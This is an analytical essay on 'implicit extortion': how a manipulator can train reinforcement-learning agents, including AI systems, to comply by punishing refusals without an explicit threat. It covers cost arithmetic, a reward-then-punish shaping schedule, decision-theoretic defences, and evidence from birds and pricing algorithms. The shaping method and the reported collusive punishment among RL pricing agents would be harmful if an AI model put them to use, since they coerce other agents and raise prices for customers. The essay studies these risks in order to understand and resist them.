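# Implicit extortion: how learning agents can be exploited without explicit threats

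## How implicit extortion works and what it costs the manipulator

Implicit extortion is a way to pressure an agent that learns from experience. A manipulator wants a target to do something, such as pay money. Without ever making a threat, the manipulator harms the target whenever it fails to comply, and over time the target learns that complying works out better. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), named the pattern in an April 2018 post. He supposed that many people had made the point before and wanted to work through it more carefully. His main worry was about AI systems that learn by reinforcement, which he thought were especially easy to exploit.

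Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. An agent that only repeated its best action so far would never find out whether another was better, so RL systems also explore. In the simplest of several schemes described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent usually takes the action it currently rates best and occasionally acts at random. Most of the manipulator's cost in implicit extortion depends on the exploration rate, written ε (epsilon), which is the share of occasions on which the agent tries an action other than the one it rates best. At ε = 0.1, for example, the agent takes the best-rated action 90% of the time and some other action the remaining 10%.

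### Extortion with and without a threat

Christiano's set-up involves two actions. The target action is what the manipulator wants the target to do, such as make a payment, leak information, buy a particular product or handicap itself in some way. The destructive action is something the manipulator can do that hurts the target but also leaves the manipulator worse off, such as spreading rumours, undercutting the target in a market or attacking it physically.

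In explicit extortion, the manipulator announces that it will take a destructive action unless the target complies. A naive target reasons that refusal will bring harm, and gives in. In implicit extortion, the manipulator announces nothing and takes the destructive action each time the target fails to comply. A naive target comes to associate refusal with bad outcomes and gradually starts to comply. The incentives are the same in both cases, and the manipulator loses little if it seldom has to do the harm. But a target can recognise an explicit threat and decide how to respond, whereas under implicit extortion it must first infer from its record of good and bad outcomes that there is a threat.

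In Christiano's most direct example, a manipulator asks the target for $100 every day and launches a costly cyberattack against it on any day the target does not pay. A person would immediately recognize the extortion, but an RL algorithm might learn only that days go better when it pays, and so keep paying.

The extortion in his other example is harder to spot. Every time a company changes its product, a manipulator runs a grassroots smear campaign against the company. The company sees that changes make people angry and begins to make fewer changes. It may be unable to tell whether someone is manipulating it or its customers really dislike change, because the evidence looks the same either way.

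Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, reasoned that a target that detects the scheme can take steps against it, so a successful attack would need a very capable adversary who knows how to stay hidden. That seems right for the cyberattacks, but it is less clear for the smear campaign, where the manipulator can hide among the complaints that customers make about changes anyway.

### The manipulator's accounts

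Harming a target takes resources, so implicit extortion benefits the manipulator only if the gains are larger. To explain how they could be, Christiano starts with a target that has already learned to comply. Such a target refuses only when it is exploring, so the manipulator has to punish it only then.

Suppose the manipulator asks for $100 at a time, and each punishment costs it $500 but does only $150 of damage to the target. The manipulator can still profit if the target rarely refuses. If the target explores at ε = 0.1, so that it refuses one request in ten, then ten requests bring in nine payments, or $900, and lead to one $500 punishment, which leaves the manipulator with $400. The target loses $1,050 over those ten requests, even though it has correctly learned that paying costs it $100 and refusing costs it $150.

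Christiano thought 10% was a high estimate of how often an agent would explore. An agent making complex, high-level decisions can't reasonably try something crazy a tenth of the time just to see what happens. If it refuses only one request in a hundred, the manipulator collects $9,900 over a hundred requests and spends $500 on one punishment, so its profit per ten requests rises from $400 to $940.

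From this he drew a general rule: extortion pays when

payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > ε.

Payment efficiency is the manipulator's benefit from the target action divided by what that action costs the target. For a cash transfer it is 1, since the manipulator receives every dollar the target loses. Destructive efficiency is the harm a punishment does to the target divided by what it costs the manipulator, here 150/500, or 0.3. The product of the two efficiencies is 0.3, so by this rule the scheme should be profitable against any target that refuses less than 30% of the time.

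That is too generous. At a refusal rate of 20%, ten requests bring in $800 and call for two punishments at $1,000, a loss of $200. The exact condition comes straight from the accounts. If G is the manipulator's gain from one act of compliance and C is the cost of one punishment, then extortion is profitable when

(1 − ε) × G > ε × C.

With G = $100 and C = $500, the manipulator breaks even at ε = 1/6, or about 17%, and loses money above that.

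Part of the gap between 17% and 30% comes from the severity of the punishment. Christiano's rule holds for a manipulator that does no more harm than necessary. In his example, any damage over $100 would make paying the better option, but the manipulator inflicts $150. At the same efficiency, inflicting $100 of damage would cost the manipulator about $333, and the break-even refusal rate would rise to 3/13, or 23%.

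The rest is an approximation. With the punishment trimmed to just above the price of complying, the exact condition becomes

payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > ε / (1 − ε),

and the rule puts plain ε on the right-hand side. In effect it credits the manipulator with a payment on every request, including the refused ones. For small ε this hardly matters: at ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.11. At ε = 0.3 it is 0.43, and the rule is badly off.

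None of this weakens Christiano's broader point much. He thought it was not too uncommon for payment efficiency to be about 1 and destructive efficiency to be above 1, and wrote that extortion is then possible whatever the value of ε. If the product of the two efficiencies is exactly 1, the manipulator breaks even when the target refuses half the time. So the claim holds for any target that complies more often than it refuses, which includes every target that has learned to comply.

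How a target explores also matters, and RL practice mostly favours the manipulator. Murphy notes that designers can shrink the exploration rate ε towards zero over time, so that the agent stops wasting effort on actions it knows to be poor. The cost of punishing such a target also shrinks towards zero. Once the target has stopped exploring, it will keep paying even if the manipulator loses interest and leaves, because it never finds out that refusing would go unpunished.

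Murphy also describes Boltzmann exploration, in which an agent tries an action less often the worse it rates that action. Against such an agent, a harsher punishment can cost the manipulator less overall. Suppose the target refuses 10% of the time when refusing costs it $150 and paying costs it $100. If the manipulator raises the cost of refusing to $200, the gap between the two options doubles and the refusal rate drops to about 1.2%. Each punishment now costs the manipulator $667 instead of $500, but it punishes so rarely that its profit on ten requests rises from $400 to a little over $900.

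### Teaching the target to pay

All of these sums assume that the target already complies. At first it does not, and the manipulator loses money. If the target pays on only one request in ten, ten requests bring in $100 and require nine punishments, which cost $4,500. Recovering this $4,400 loss would take 110 requests at the later rate of profit, and the manipulator may have to take many such losses before the target learns anything. Christiano accepted that this could be a major hurdle, even where the scheme would be worth it in the long run.

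He gets around this by having the manipulator begin with rewards. The manipulator first pays the target $20 every time the target sends $10. Once the target notices that sending money works well, the manipulator gradually lowers the payment towards $10, always leaving the target some profit, so that the habit becomes more entrenched. When the target is sending money consistently, the manipulator starts to punish failures to send, and increases the punishment as it withdraws the remaining reward.

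This works because an RL agent responds to the difference between its options. Suppose the target at first gets $20 back whenever it sends $10, so sending leaves it $10 better off than doing nothing. By the end, it gets nothing back for sending, but suffers $20 of damage if it doesn't send. Sending is still $10 better than not sending, even though the target now loses $10 each time.

The manipulator must keep up the reward until the target has learned that refusing is punished. Suppose the target keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and revises an estimate only when it takes that action. It can then learn about the punishment only by refusing, which it rarely does by this stage. If each refusal causes $20 of damage and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result, the target must refuse seven times before it rates refusing as worse than a $10 loss. That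 takes about 70 requests at an exploration rate of ε = 0.1 and about 700 at ε = 0.01. Low exploration therefore slows this learning, although it makes it cheaper to keep the target paying afterwards. If the manipulator withdraws the reward too soon, the target will go back to keeping its money.

### Which learners are vulnerable

Christiano argued that model-based agents are no less vulnerable to implicit extortion than agents trained with policy-gradient methods. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly, making whatever the agent did before a high reward more likely, without representing why the reward came. A model-based agent learns how its environment responds to its actions, then uses that knowledge to plan. Christiano reasoned that such an agent would learn, accurately, that failing to do what the manipulator wants leads to harm, and would therefore choose to comply.

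Christiano argued that a learner is exposed to implicit extortion because it learns from experience which actions lead to which results, without understanding why, and acts on what it has learned. This way of learning is very general and hard to give up. Many causal processes are too complicated to model explicitly, and anyone who refused to learn about them by trial and error would be at a serious disadvantage against those who learned that way. He concluded that everyone has to live with some risk of implicit extortion.

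Organisations can be manipulated this way too. A firm may drop a practice because it has always turned out badly, even though nobody is quite sure why. A manipulator who can arrange the bad results can therefore steer the firm.

People are somewhat less vulnerable. They are vindictive enough to resist extortion even when resisting hurts them, and they can reason explicitly about what giving in will lead to. They also tend to be wary of acting on a correlation they can't explain, or when they suspect manipulation. But most of these defenses help only once a person has noticed the extortion. Christiano imagines a social network that subtly punishes people who don't visit regularly, for instance by adjusting how much social feedback they get. A user might just find that staying away feels bad.

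In reply to a reader, Christiano agreed that an RL agent could also have a vindictive streak if its designers wrote one into the reward function. His argument applies to agents whose reward does not already contain such a defence, and he thought these agents could not acquire it by ordinary learning. The main penalty for giving in is that other would-be manipulators learn from the agent's past behaviour that it gives in. That penalty arrives late, over a longer period than the one in which the agent adjusts its policy, so the agent cannot trace it back to giving in.

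### Evolution, and a possible case among birds

Evolution works entirely by correlation, favouring whatever happened to go along with survival, and has no check against extortion. Christiano argues that so little exploits it because doing so takes too long. A manipulator must keep up its punishments over many generations of the target population, and few agents plan that far ahead or behave with enough sophistication.

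Christiano thought that something like implicit extortion does appear where the gap in time horizons is large enough, and gave the example of how people treat bacteria. When some bacteria develop resistance to antibiotic A, doctors make an extra effort to kill them with antibiotic B, which punishes bacteria for becoming resistant to A. This would be impractical if resistance to A were widespread, but it is manageable while resistance is rare. The low frequency of resistance corresponds to ε. Christiano added that the policy would be worthwhile for humanity even if the side effects of B were much worse than the infection, although people would probably fail to coordinate on it in that case.

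A closer parallel may exist among brood parasites, birds that lay their eggs in other species' nests and leave the hosts to raise the young. Some biologists suspect these parasites of "mafia" behaviour, in which they destroy the nests of hosts that throw out the foreign egg. Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested this on prothonotary warblers in Illinois, using nest boxes that other predators could not reach. They removed the cowbird egg from some nests and left it in others. Where cowbirds still had access, raiders struck 56% of the nests without the egg and 6% of those that kept it. Raiders struck none of the nests closed to cowbirds. Nests that lost the cowbird egg but stayed open to cowbirds produced 60% fewer warbler young than nests that kept it, so the hosts did better when the egg stayed. Because the researchers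 removed the eggs, the experiment is evidence that cowbirds punish rejection and that the punishment harms hosts, more than evidence that warblers learn from it.

Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, found in a theoretical model that retaliation can evolve when hosts change their behaviour after a raid. Once raids are common, hosts do best to accept the egg at once. Parasites that never retaliate then do better than those that do, because they benefit from the compliance that others have enforced. Hosts go back to rejecting eggs, and the cycle starts again. Christiano's manipulator avoids this problem because it collects the payments that its own punishments secure.

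The field evidence is mixed. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, found the opposite pattern in dark-eyed juncos in Virginia, where nests did better when researchers had removed the cowbird egg. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept the egg fledged any juncos. These juncos may be a poor place to look for extortion, since a host that loses nearly everything by complying has little reason to comply.

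The raids could also be explained by "farming", in which parasites sometimes destroy a nest so that the owners lay again, giving the parasites another chance to add their own egg. In *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016) point out that observers have trouble telling farming from retaliation. In the Illinois experiment, raiders struck 20% of the nests that had never held a cowbird egg, which suggests that some farming also took place. Biologists could separate the two only by controlling which nests kept the egg and which nests cowbirds could reach. The company facing a smear campaign has the same problem, but usually can't run such an experiment.

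Christiano saw no general remedy. He thought decision theory offered no simple fix either, because even an agent that refuses extortion on principle has to recognise it first. In his view, the risk has to be managed case by case, by considering who might want to manipulate the target, what they stand to gain and what leverage they have.

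## Whether a policy of refusing extortion protects the target

Many people feel that they should never give in to extortion, even when refusing does them more harm. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests this may be because the strongest effect of giving in is to encourage others to extort the same target. Some decision theorists argue that an agent with the right decision theory would hardly ever face extortion. But they mostly have explicit threats in mind, and it is unclear how much this would protect a target that sees only a pattern of bad outcomes.

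### The case for refusing

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes the case for refusing with an example called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She wants the money but not the exposure, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right. The victim then gets a letter explaining the situation.

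An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects. When the letter arrives, the program is already running and the victim cannot change that. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so a CDT agent pays. The blackmailer sends the letter because she can predict this.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT) instead. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks what the world would be like if that procedure had a different output. The blackmailer has modelled the same procedure, so her prediction would change with its output. The agent therefore compares a world in which it loses $1,000 with a world in which she never starts the program. It refuses, and would do so even after receiving the letter, so it never receives one if the blackmailer predicts perfectly.

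The argument survives a small amount of error. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. An agent that pays always gets the letter and always loses $1,000. An agent that refuses gets the letter 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, which averages out at $900. Refusing is still better, but only just, since the two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%. (The paper has an FDT agent paying at an error rate of 0.011%. This looks like a misprint for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.)

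The blackmailer has to be this accurate only because the threatened harm is a thousand times the demand. In Christiano's figures, complying costs $100 and refusing costs $150, so refusal would be the better policy if the blackmailer targeted refusers less than two-thirds as often as payers.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, leads to the same choice. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) illustrate the appeal of this with a researcher who can release a computer virus into the stock market. The virus will cost the researcher and an AI trading system $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. A trading system that follows CDT pays once the virus is out,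 but a designer who follows CDT and chooses the system's design beforehand would build one that refuses.

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself only partly escapes this problem. It will commit to refusing anyone who studies it after the change. But if the researcher already has its original code, the agent reasons that committing now can't causally affect what the researcher concludes from that code, and would only increase its loss if the virus comes. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might pay $49 million to stop someone from fixing it. A UDT agent assumes that its earlier code, facing the same question, would reach the same answer, so it commits. The researcher foresees this and leaves it alone.

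### When the target sees no threat

In these examples the agent knows there is a blackmailer and that the blackmailer has predicted its behaviour. Christiano agreed that UDT typically avoids extortion, because a UDT agent sees a logical link from "I give in to extortion" to "I get extorted". The same link exists in implicit extortion, but an agent can't use it unless it knows that the correlation it observes comes from a manipulator. The company in Christiano's smear-campaign example knows only that customers get angry when it changes its product.

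The company can't ignore every such pattern either, since most angry customers are really angry. Christiano gave no figures for how suspicious a target should be, but a simple calculation, which is not his, gives an idea. Suppose complying with a pattern costs the target $100, and ignoring one that comes from a natural hazard costs $150. Suppose also that a manipulator will appear only if it predicts that the target will comply. Let p be the probability, before the target has observed anything, that the potential source of the pattern is a manipulator and not a natural hazard.

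A target with a policy of complying pays $100 either way. A target with a policy of ignoring the pattern loses $150 if the hazard is natural. It loses nothing otherwise, because the manipulator stays away. Ignoring the pattern is therefore the better policy only if

150 × (1 − p) < 100,

which means that p must be greater than 1/3. At p = 10%, ignoring costs $135 on average, so a UDT agent complies and any manipulator collects. Few companies would put the chance of a hidden smear campaign as high as one in three, and a target that has never thought of the possibility acts as though p were zero.

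If a target with a policy of ignoring the pattern does see it, the target can infer that the hazard is natural, because a manipulator would have had nothing to gain by creating it. The target must still ignore the pattern and lose the $150, because a manipulator could predict and exploit an exception made here.

### Reputation, and why a learner misses it

An agent can have a reason to refuse extortion without using UDT or FDT. Would-be manipulators learn from a target's past behaviour, so paying today leads to more demands later, and Christiano pointed out that even a CDT agent would count that as a cost. In the $100 example, paying is $50 cheaper than refusing on any given day, so a CDT agent would refuse if it expected each payment to cause more than $50 in extra losses later.

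Reputation depends on how an action looks from outside. In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's post *Blackmail, continued*, a doctor in Finland described relatives who threaten complaints or bad press unless a fairly healthy grandparent goes straight from hospital to a nursing home. The doctor had not given in, but on a couple of occasions the relatives' demand was also the right medical decision, and the doctor worried about the signal that agreeing would send.

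Christiano's RL agent doesn't account for the losses from attracting new manipulators because they come too late. Refusing leads to $150 of damage the same day, but a new manipulator, attracted by a long record of payments, might turn up a year later.

The agent is unlikely to learn the value of a reputation for refusing through exploration, because it would have to refuse for long enough to build one. If it refuses one request in ten at random, the chance that it refuses all of the next ten is one in ten billion.

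One reader objected that a manipulator also has to plan for the long term, so RL agents should be as bad at extortion as they are at resisting it. Christiano replied that the manipulators could be other kinds of agents, including people and AI systems that imitate people.

### Manipulators who punish refusers anyway

Refusal deters only a manipulator that takes the target's policy into account. Let q be the probability that a manipulator goes after a target that refuses. In the calculation above, q was zero. In general, ignoring the pattern is the better policy only if

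p × (1 − q) > 1/3.

If the manipulator predicts so badly that it goes after half of all refusers, p has to be above 2/3 to justify refusing in a single encounter. If q is 2/3 or more, no degree of suspicion justifies refusing in a single encounter.

A manipulator that can't predict the target may still learn from its losses over many encounters. In the cyberattack example, every refusal costs the manipulator $500 and brings in nothing. Suppose it gives up after 20 days. A target that refused throughout has lost $3,000, which is what it would have paid over 30 days, so from day 31 it is better off than if it had paid. But the target doesn't know how long the manipulator will last, and the manipulator has good reason to continue if it thinks the target is about to give in.

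Armstrong's post describes a case, the US justice system, in which refusing may not help at all because the threat is aimed at a whole group. Prosecutors pile up charges and threaten an enormous sentence so that the accused will accept a lesser charge and avoid a trial. When someone occasionally refuses, the prosecutor makes an example of them. Announcing in advance that you will refuse may just make you the example. If everyone followed UDT, everyone would refuse and prosecutors would stop making the threats. Since not everyone does, Armstrong concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in.

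One commenter imagined ten UDT agents among a thousand CDT agents. With Christiano's figures, a manipulator that demands $100 from each agent collects $100,000 and spends $5,000 punishing the ten who refuse. Those ten each lose $50 more than the agents who pay, without protecting anyone. The scheme loses money only if more than one target in six refuses.

Refusers might do better if they could identify themselves. But, as another commenter noted, payers would also have to know that the blackmailer can tell refusers from payers. Otherwise they would see refusers go unpunished and start to refuse too, so the blackmailer would have to punish everyone who refuses. A prosecutor may also just follow a script, threatening everybody and treating whoever refuses harshly, in which case identifying oneself as a refuser would not help. The reply was that prosecutors follow the script because it works.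 Estimates in the discussion were that 90% or more of cases end in plea bargains, and the courts could not cope if all those defendants insisted on a trial.

Group refusal could work, but it takes coordination. Coordinating is hard even for defendants who know they face the same threat. It is harder for targets of implicit extortion, who may not know that they are targets, let alone who the others are.

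### Giving in some of the time

In September 2024 Mikhail Samin proposed a policy between always giving in to threats and always refusing: give in with a probability just low enough to make the threat unprofitable. He took the idea from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky and explained it with a game in which two players divide $10. One player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player considers $5 fair but is offered $4. Always accepting would encourage low offers, but always rejecting would forfeit $4 each time. Samin's player accepts slightly less than five times in six. Since the proposer keeps $6 when the offer is accepted, the proposer averages just under the $5 that a fair offer would have brought.

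In Christiano's $100 example, the fraction also happens to be five-sixths, because the manipulator breaks even when the target refuses one request in six. A target that pays just under five-sixths of the time loses about $108 per request ($83 in payments and $25 in damage), compared with $100 if it always paid and $150 if it always refused. For about $8 more per request than always paying, the target removes the manipulator's reason to continue, and it loses nothing more if the manipulator leaves.

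The same policy is useful when the target isn't sure that there is a manipulator. Against a natural hazard, complying five times in six also costs about $108. If we assume, as before, that a manipulator stays away when it foresees no profit, partial compliance is better than full compliance whenever p is above 1/13, or about 8%, while outright refusal is better than full compliance only when p is above 1/3. Samin did not apply his rule to hidden manipulators, but it may help most there, because a target could reasonably see an 8% chance of manipulation in many situations.

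To use the rule, however, the target has to know how much the manipulator gains from compliance and how much it loses by punishing. If a punishment costs the manipulator $200 rather than $500, a target that gives in five-sixths of the time leaves it an average profit of $50 per request. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all, which means bearing the full cost of refusing.

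A reader of Samin's proposal raised a harder problem. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you swerve, whatever your decision theory. Manipulators therefore have an incentive to look like boulders, parts of nature that don't respond to what anyone else does. Samin answered that you should swerve for natural boulders, but not for those that someone has set up to influence your behaviour. This deals with an extortionist who openly adopts a fixed rule, or sends an underling with no power to negotiate. But it requires knowing where the boulder came from, and the target of implicit extortion may not know.

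### Is refusing rational?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, rejects the advice to refuse, even when the threat is explicit. He imagines someone with a ruinous secret who can keep it from coming out by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but imperfect predictor. The victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing has no value as a signal. An FDT agent would refuse and be ruined. Schwarz calls this insane, because the blackmail has already happened and the victim can no longer avoid it.

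In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, the blogger Heighn defends refusing to pay. If the blackmailer errs only once in a googol (10^100) cases, Heighn argues, the near-certain loss of $1 from being someone who pays is much worse than the tiny chance of losing $1,000,000 from being someone who refuses. Heighn therefore asks which decision theory you would want to run, knowing that you might meet a blackmailer. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that this is the wrong question, because a theory of rational choice should tell you what to do in the situation you are in. It accepts that nobody disputes which types of agent do better on average.

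A target that only wants protection doesn't need to settle much of this dispute. Schwarz accepts that known FDT agents would face blackmail less often, but he says a CDT agent could get the same benefit if it were built to care about more than its own losses. An agent with enough pride would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to separate the question of whether to keep commitments from the question of which acts are rational. He treats refusal as loyalty to one's past self and leaves the second question to ordinary decision theory. Neither pride nor loyalty to a past self helps a target that hasn't noticed the extortion.

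Martín Soto's objection to updateless agents bears more directly on whether refusal protects the target. An updateless agent does whatever looks best from its prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, and priors can differ widely between agents. In the example above, a target with p = 30% complies and a target with p = 40% refuses, although both face the same pattern. Manipulators also have priors, and one that expects most targets to give in may commit to punishing every refusal, while a target that expects manipulators to back down commits to refusing every demand. Each then follows the policy that looked best from its prior, and with Christiano's figures they lose $650 between them each time the demand is repeated.

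Soto worries that agents will rush into commitments like these before they have thought much about each other, because a side that learns its opponent won't back down has a reason to yield. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the problem remains because the agent must still decide in advance which information its actions will depend on. If it allows itself to yield to an opponent that truly won't back down, it avoids a ruinous fight but gives opponents a reason to become unyielding. Soto found no rule for making this trade-off that works for every prior the agent might have.

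## Whether implicit extortion is a distinct problem, and how serious it is

The argument so far assumes that extortion differs from the other ways the world rewards some actions and punishes others. A commenter on Christiano's post, *Implicit extortion*, doubted this. The commenter suggested that the account would describe almost any sort of learning if we called the manipulator an "actor", the target an "agent" and the destructive action an "additional action". For example, someone who starts carrying an umbrella after getting wet a few times could be described as giving in to a threat from the rain.

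The commenter also thought Christiano had considered too few options for the target. A rational agent would look at the whole future. Besides paying or suffering, it could move to another city, make a counteroffer or try to deter the other side. On this view, the same reasoning covers explicit extortion, implicit extortion and bad weather. But an agent can't deter bad weather, even though it can move away from it.

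### Telling a threat from a trade

Christiano replied that extortion differs from trade in how your reputation affects you. You are worse off if other people expect you to pay extorters, but better off if they expect you to pay trading partners. He offered this as a possible definition and said there might be better ones.

The commenter still saw no clear line, since people pay only when they expect to be better off than if they hadn't, and gave three cases to classify: a seller who won't give you a hamburger unless you pay $5, someone who will put a lock on your storage unit unless you pay $60, and a latte that might be made with a little less care if you don't tip every day.

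Christiano then added that a person makes a threat because they expect you to change your behaviour in response, whereas it rains whether or not you would respond with an umbrella. This distinguishes extortion from rain, but not from selling a hamburger, because the seller also makes the offer expecting people to pay. The reputation test classifies the hamburger sale as trade, as we would expect, because someone known never to pay gets no hamburgers.

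Whether demanding $60 to open your storage unit is extortion depends on who controls the lock and what the money is for. If a stranger has locked you out, the demand is extortion. The stranger gains nothing by locking out someone who will never pay, so a reputation for refusing protects you. If the storage company is asking for the month's rent, the demand is not extortion. The company would never have rented the unit to a known non-payer, so you are better off if it expects you to pay. A company could also charge rent and extort you, by letting you move in at the agreed rent and then demanding another $60 once your furniture is inside.

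The latte is the least clear case. The barista may take extra trouble for people who tip, so that a reputation for tipping gets a customer better coffee. Or the barista may make good coffee by default and spoil it for customers who might be trained to tip, so that a customer known never to tip would get good coffee. In both cases, the customer's experience is that the coffee is worse on days without a tip.

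The reputation test also fails when manipulators punish targets even when they are known to refuse. If the manipulator in Christiano's cyberattack example attacks known refusers more than two-thirds of the time, a target is better off with a reputation for paying, so the test classifies the manipulator as a trading partner.

*Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) proposed a test for contract law that avoids this problem. Under this test, a threat is contrived if the threatened action would not have happened if nobody could make the threat. If the action would have happened anyway, telling the other side about it is only a warning. In implicit extortion nobody states a threat, so the test becomes whether the manipulator would still do the harm if the target could not learn from it.

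In the cyberattack example, the manipulator would not attack without the prospect of payment, because each attack costs it money. This is true even if it attacks every target that refuses to pay. By contrast, a competitor that can earn $50 by cutting its price, at a cost of $150 to the target, would cut the price anyway. If it offers to hold off for $100, both firms gain from the deal, although Elhauge accepts that the law may forbid such agreements because they harm third parties, in this case the customers.

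Elhauge argues that banning contrived threats benefits even the people who would make them, because their contract partners would otherwise demand better terms in advance. The argument applies only between parties to a contract, so it doesn't cover a stranger who uses a cyberattack. The test works without a contract but requires knowing what would otherwise have happened. In the latte example, that means knowing how the barista would work in a café without tips.

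Sometimes the harm had some chance of happening anyway. Elhauge discusses a couple who wanted to get out of buying a house and threatened to resell it to an undesirable buyer, which would have lowered the value of the seller's neighbouring land. They might have sold to such a buyer anyway, but the threat raised the chance to 100%, and Elhauge counts it as contrived for that reason. The company in Christiano's smear-campaign example may be in a similar position. If three product changes in ten would have angered customers anyway, and the manipulator makes sure that all ten do, the company just sees ten angry reactions, though the manipulator is responsible for seven of them.

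The commenter was right that the learning is the same in all these cases. Christiano more or less agreed, since he blamed the problem on a very general way of learning from experience. But implicit extortion differs from a case like learning to carry an umbrella in the rain, because the target's policy can affect how often the harm occurs. A habit of paying can attract more manipulators.

### Whether learners should treat agents differently

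One reader thought the core problem was that basic RL doesn't distinguish agents from the rest of the environment. It handles rain, which comes with clouds, the same way as water balloons, which come with the comic-strip boy Calvin.

Christiano saw no reason to treat agents specially, because everything is made of atoms and "agent" didn't seem to him to be a natural category. He attributed the problem to a decision theory that ignores the logical consequences of a choice, a lack of foresight about what paying teaches others, and a target's failure to recognise either kind of consequence when it would respond well if it did.

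Sorting the world into agents and non-agents would give some wrong answers. The automatic program in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail example is hardly an agent, yet a policy of refusing deters the person who starts it. A Calvin who throws balloons at everybody for fun is an agent, but your policy won't stop him. Still, the reply to Christiano was also reasonable: people find concepts like "agent" and "extortion" very useful, and functional decision theory, though simpler in principle, may never be practical to compute outside toy problems.

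Something like the reader's proposal works for explicit threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to make language models treat a threat to burn money like a threat to spend the same money on hurting the user. The other side could then threaten to burn money instead, and the user would lose nothing if the threat were carried out. In one method, a first prompt asks the model whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, a second has it rewrite that as a threat to hurt the user, and a third has it respond. On 101 scenarios, this did about as well as retraining the model and much better than a single instruction. It also had the fewest side effects, because the model handles anything it doesn't recognise as a threat in its usual way. But the threats in these scenarios are explicit, while a target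 of implicit extortion would have to detect the threat from a record of losses.

Designers could instead build resistance into the reward. They could reward vindictiveness, which Christiano conceded was possible, or reward an agent for doing whatever a chosen decision theory recommends. He thought humans could plausibly count as reinforcement learners only with a very carefully constructed reward function, since people do things like die for a cause.

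An agent built this way must still recognise extortion. One rewarded for defying whatever punishes it would leave its umbrella at home.

### Retaliation among pricing algorithms

Research on pricing algorithms gives some idea of how hard it is to recognise punishment. When a firm cuts its price and a rival follows, the rival may be punishing the firm or just making the most profitable response.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that pairs of simple RL agents, each setting a price in a simulated market, learned to charge more than they would under competition. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut the other for a single round, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to high prices. The researchers interpreted this as learned reward and punishment. If they were right, each agent discouraged the other from undercutting by harming it without an announced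 threat, as in implicit extortion, except that here both firms gain at their customers' expense.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) looked more closely at such responses, using the same kind of market with 33 possible prices. A simple RL module set each agent's price, and an attached language model had almost no influence on it. The researchers varied whether an agent kept the same partner or changed partners, whether it could see its rival's prices, and whether the two could exchange messages. They preregistered their main tests and ran each of the eight combinations five times, for 8,000 rounds.

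Keeping the same partner raised profits by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35) on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly), and profits rose in all twenty paired comparisons. The effect was just as large when agents could not see their rival's prices and so could not punish a price cut. In that condition, permanent partners averaged 0.53 and changing partners 0.23, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

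To measure retaliation, they froze the trained agents, let each pair settle, and forced one firm to price four steps below its rival. They followed the pair for 25 rounds and compared it with the same pair left alone. They then subtracted the price cut the rival would have made if it had chosen the most profitable response to the latest price it faced, which in Elhauge's terms is what the rival would have done anyway.

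This ordinary best-responding accounted for 48% of the apparent punishment when partners were permanent, prices were visible and there were no messages. It accounted for 71% and 51% in two other set-ups with visible prices, and for more than 100% in the last. These figures are somewhat too high, because in 43% of the trials the forced cut was too small for the rival's pricing module to detect. Without those trials, the first three shares fall to 40%, 50% and 32%. Some of the rest may be real punishment. The registered test of whether permanent partners punish more was inconclusive, and it had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers cared about.

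Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, are more sceptical. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents and reproduced the original pattern, with the rival cutting its price after a forced undercut in 1,013 pairs. But when they forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs. Responding to a price rise this way is an odd way to discourage undercutting, though a punishment rule could in principle react to any departure from the usual price. In about nine in ten pairs, the frozen agents went back to the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point, so their return to high prices after an undercut is weak evidence about why they returned.

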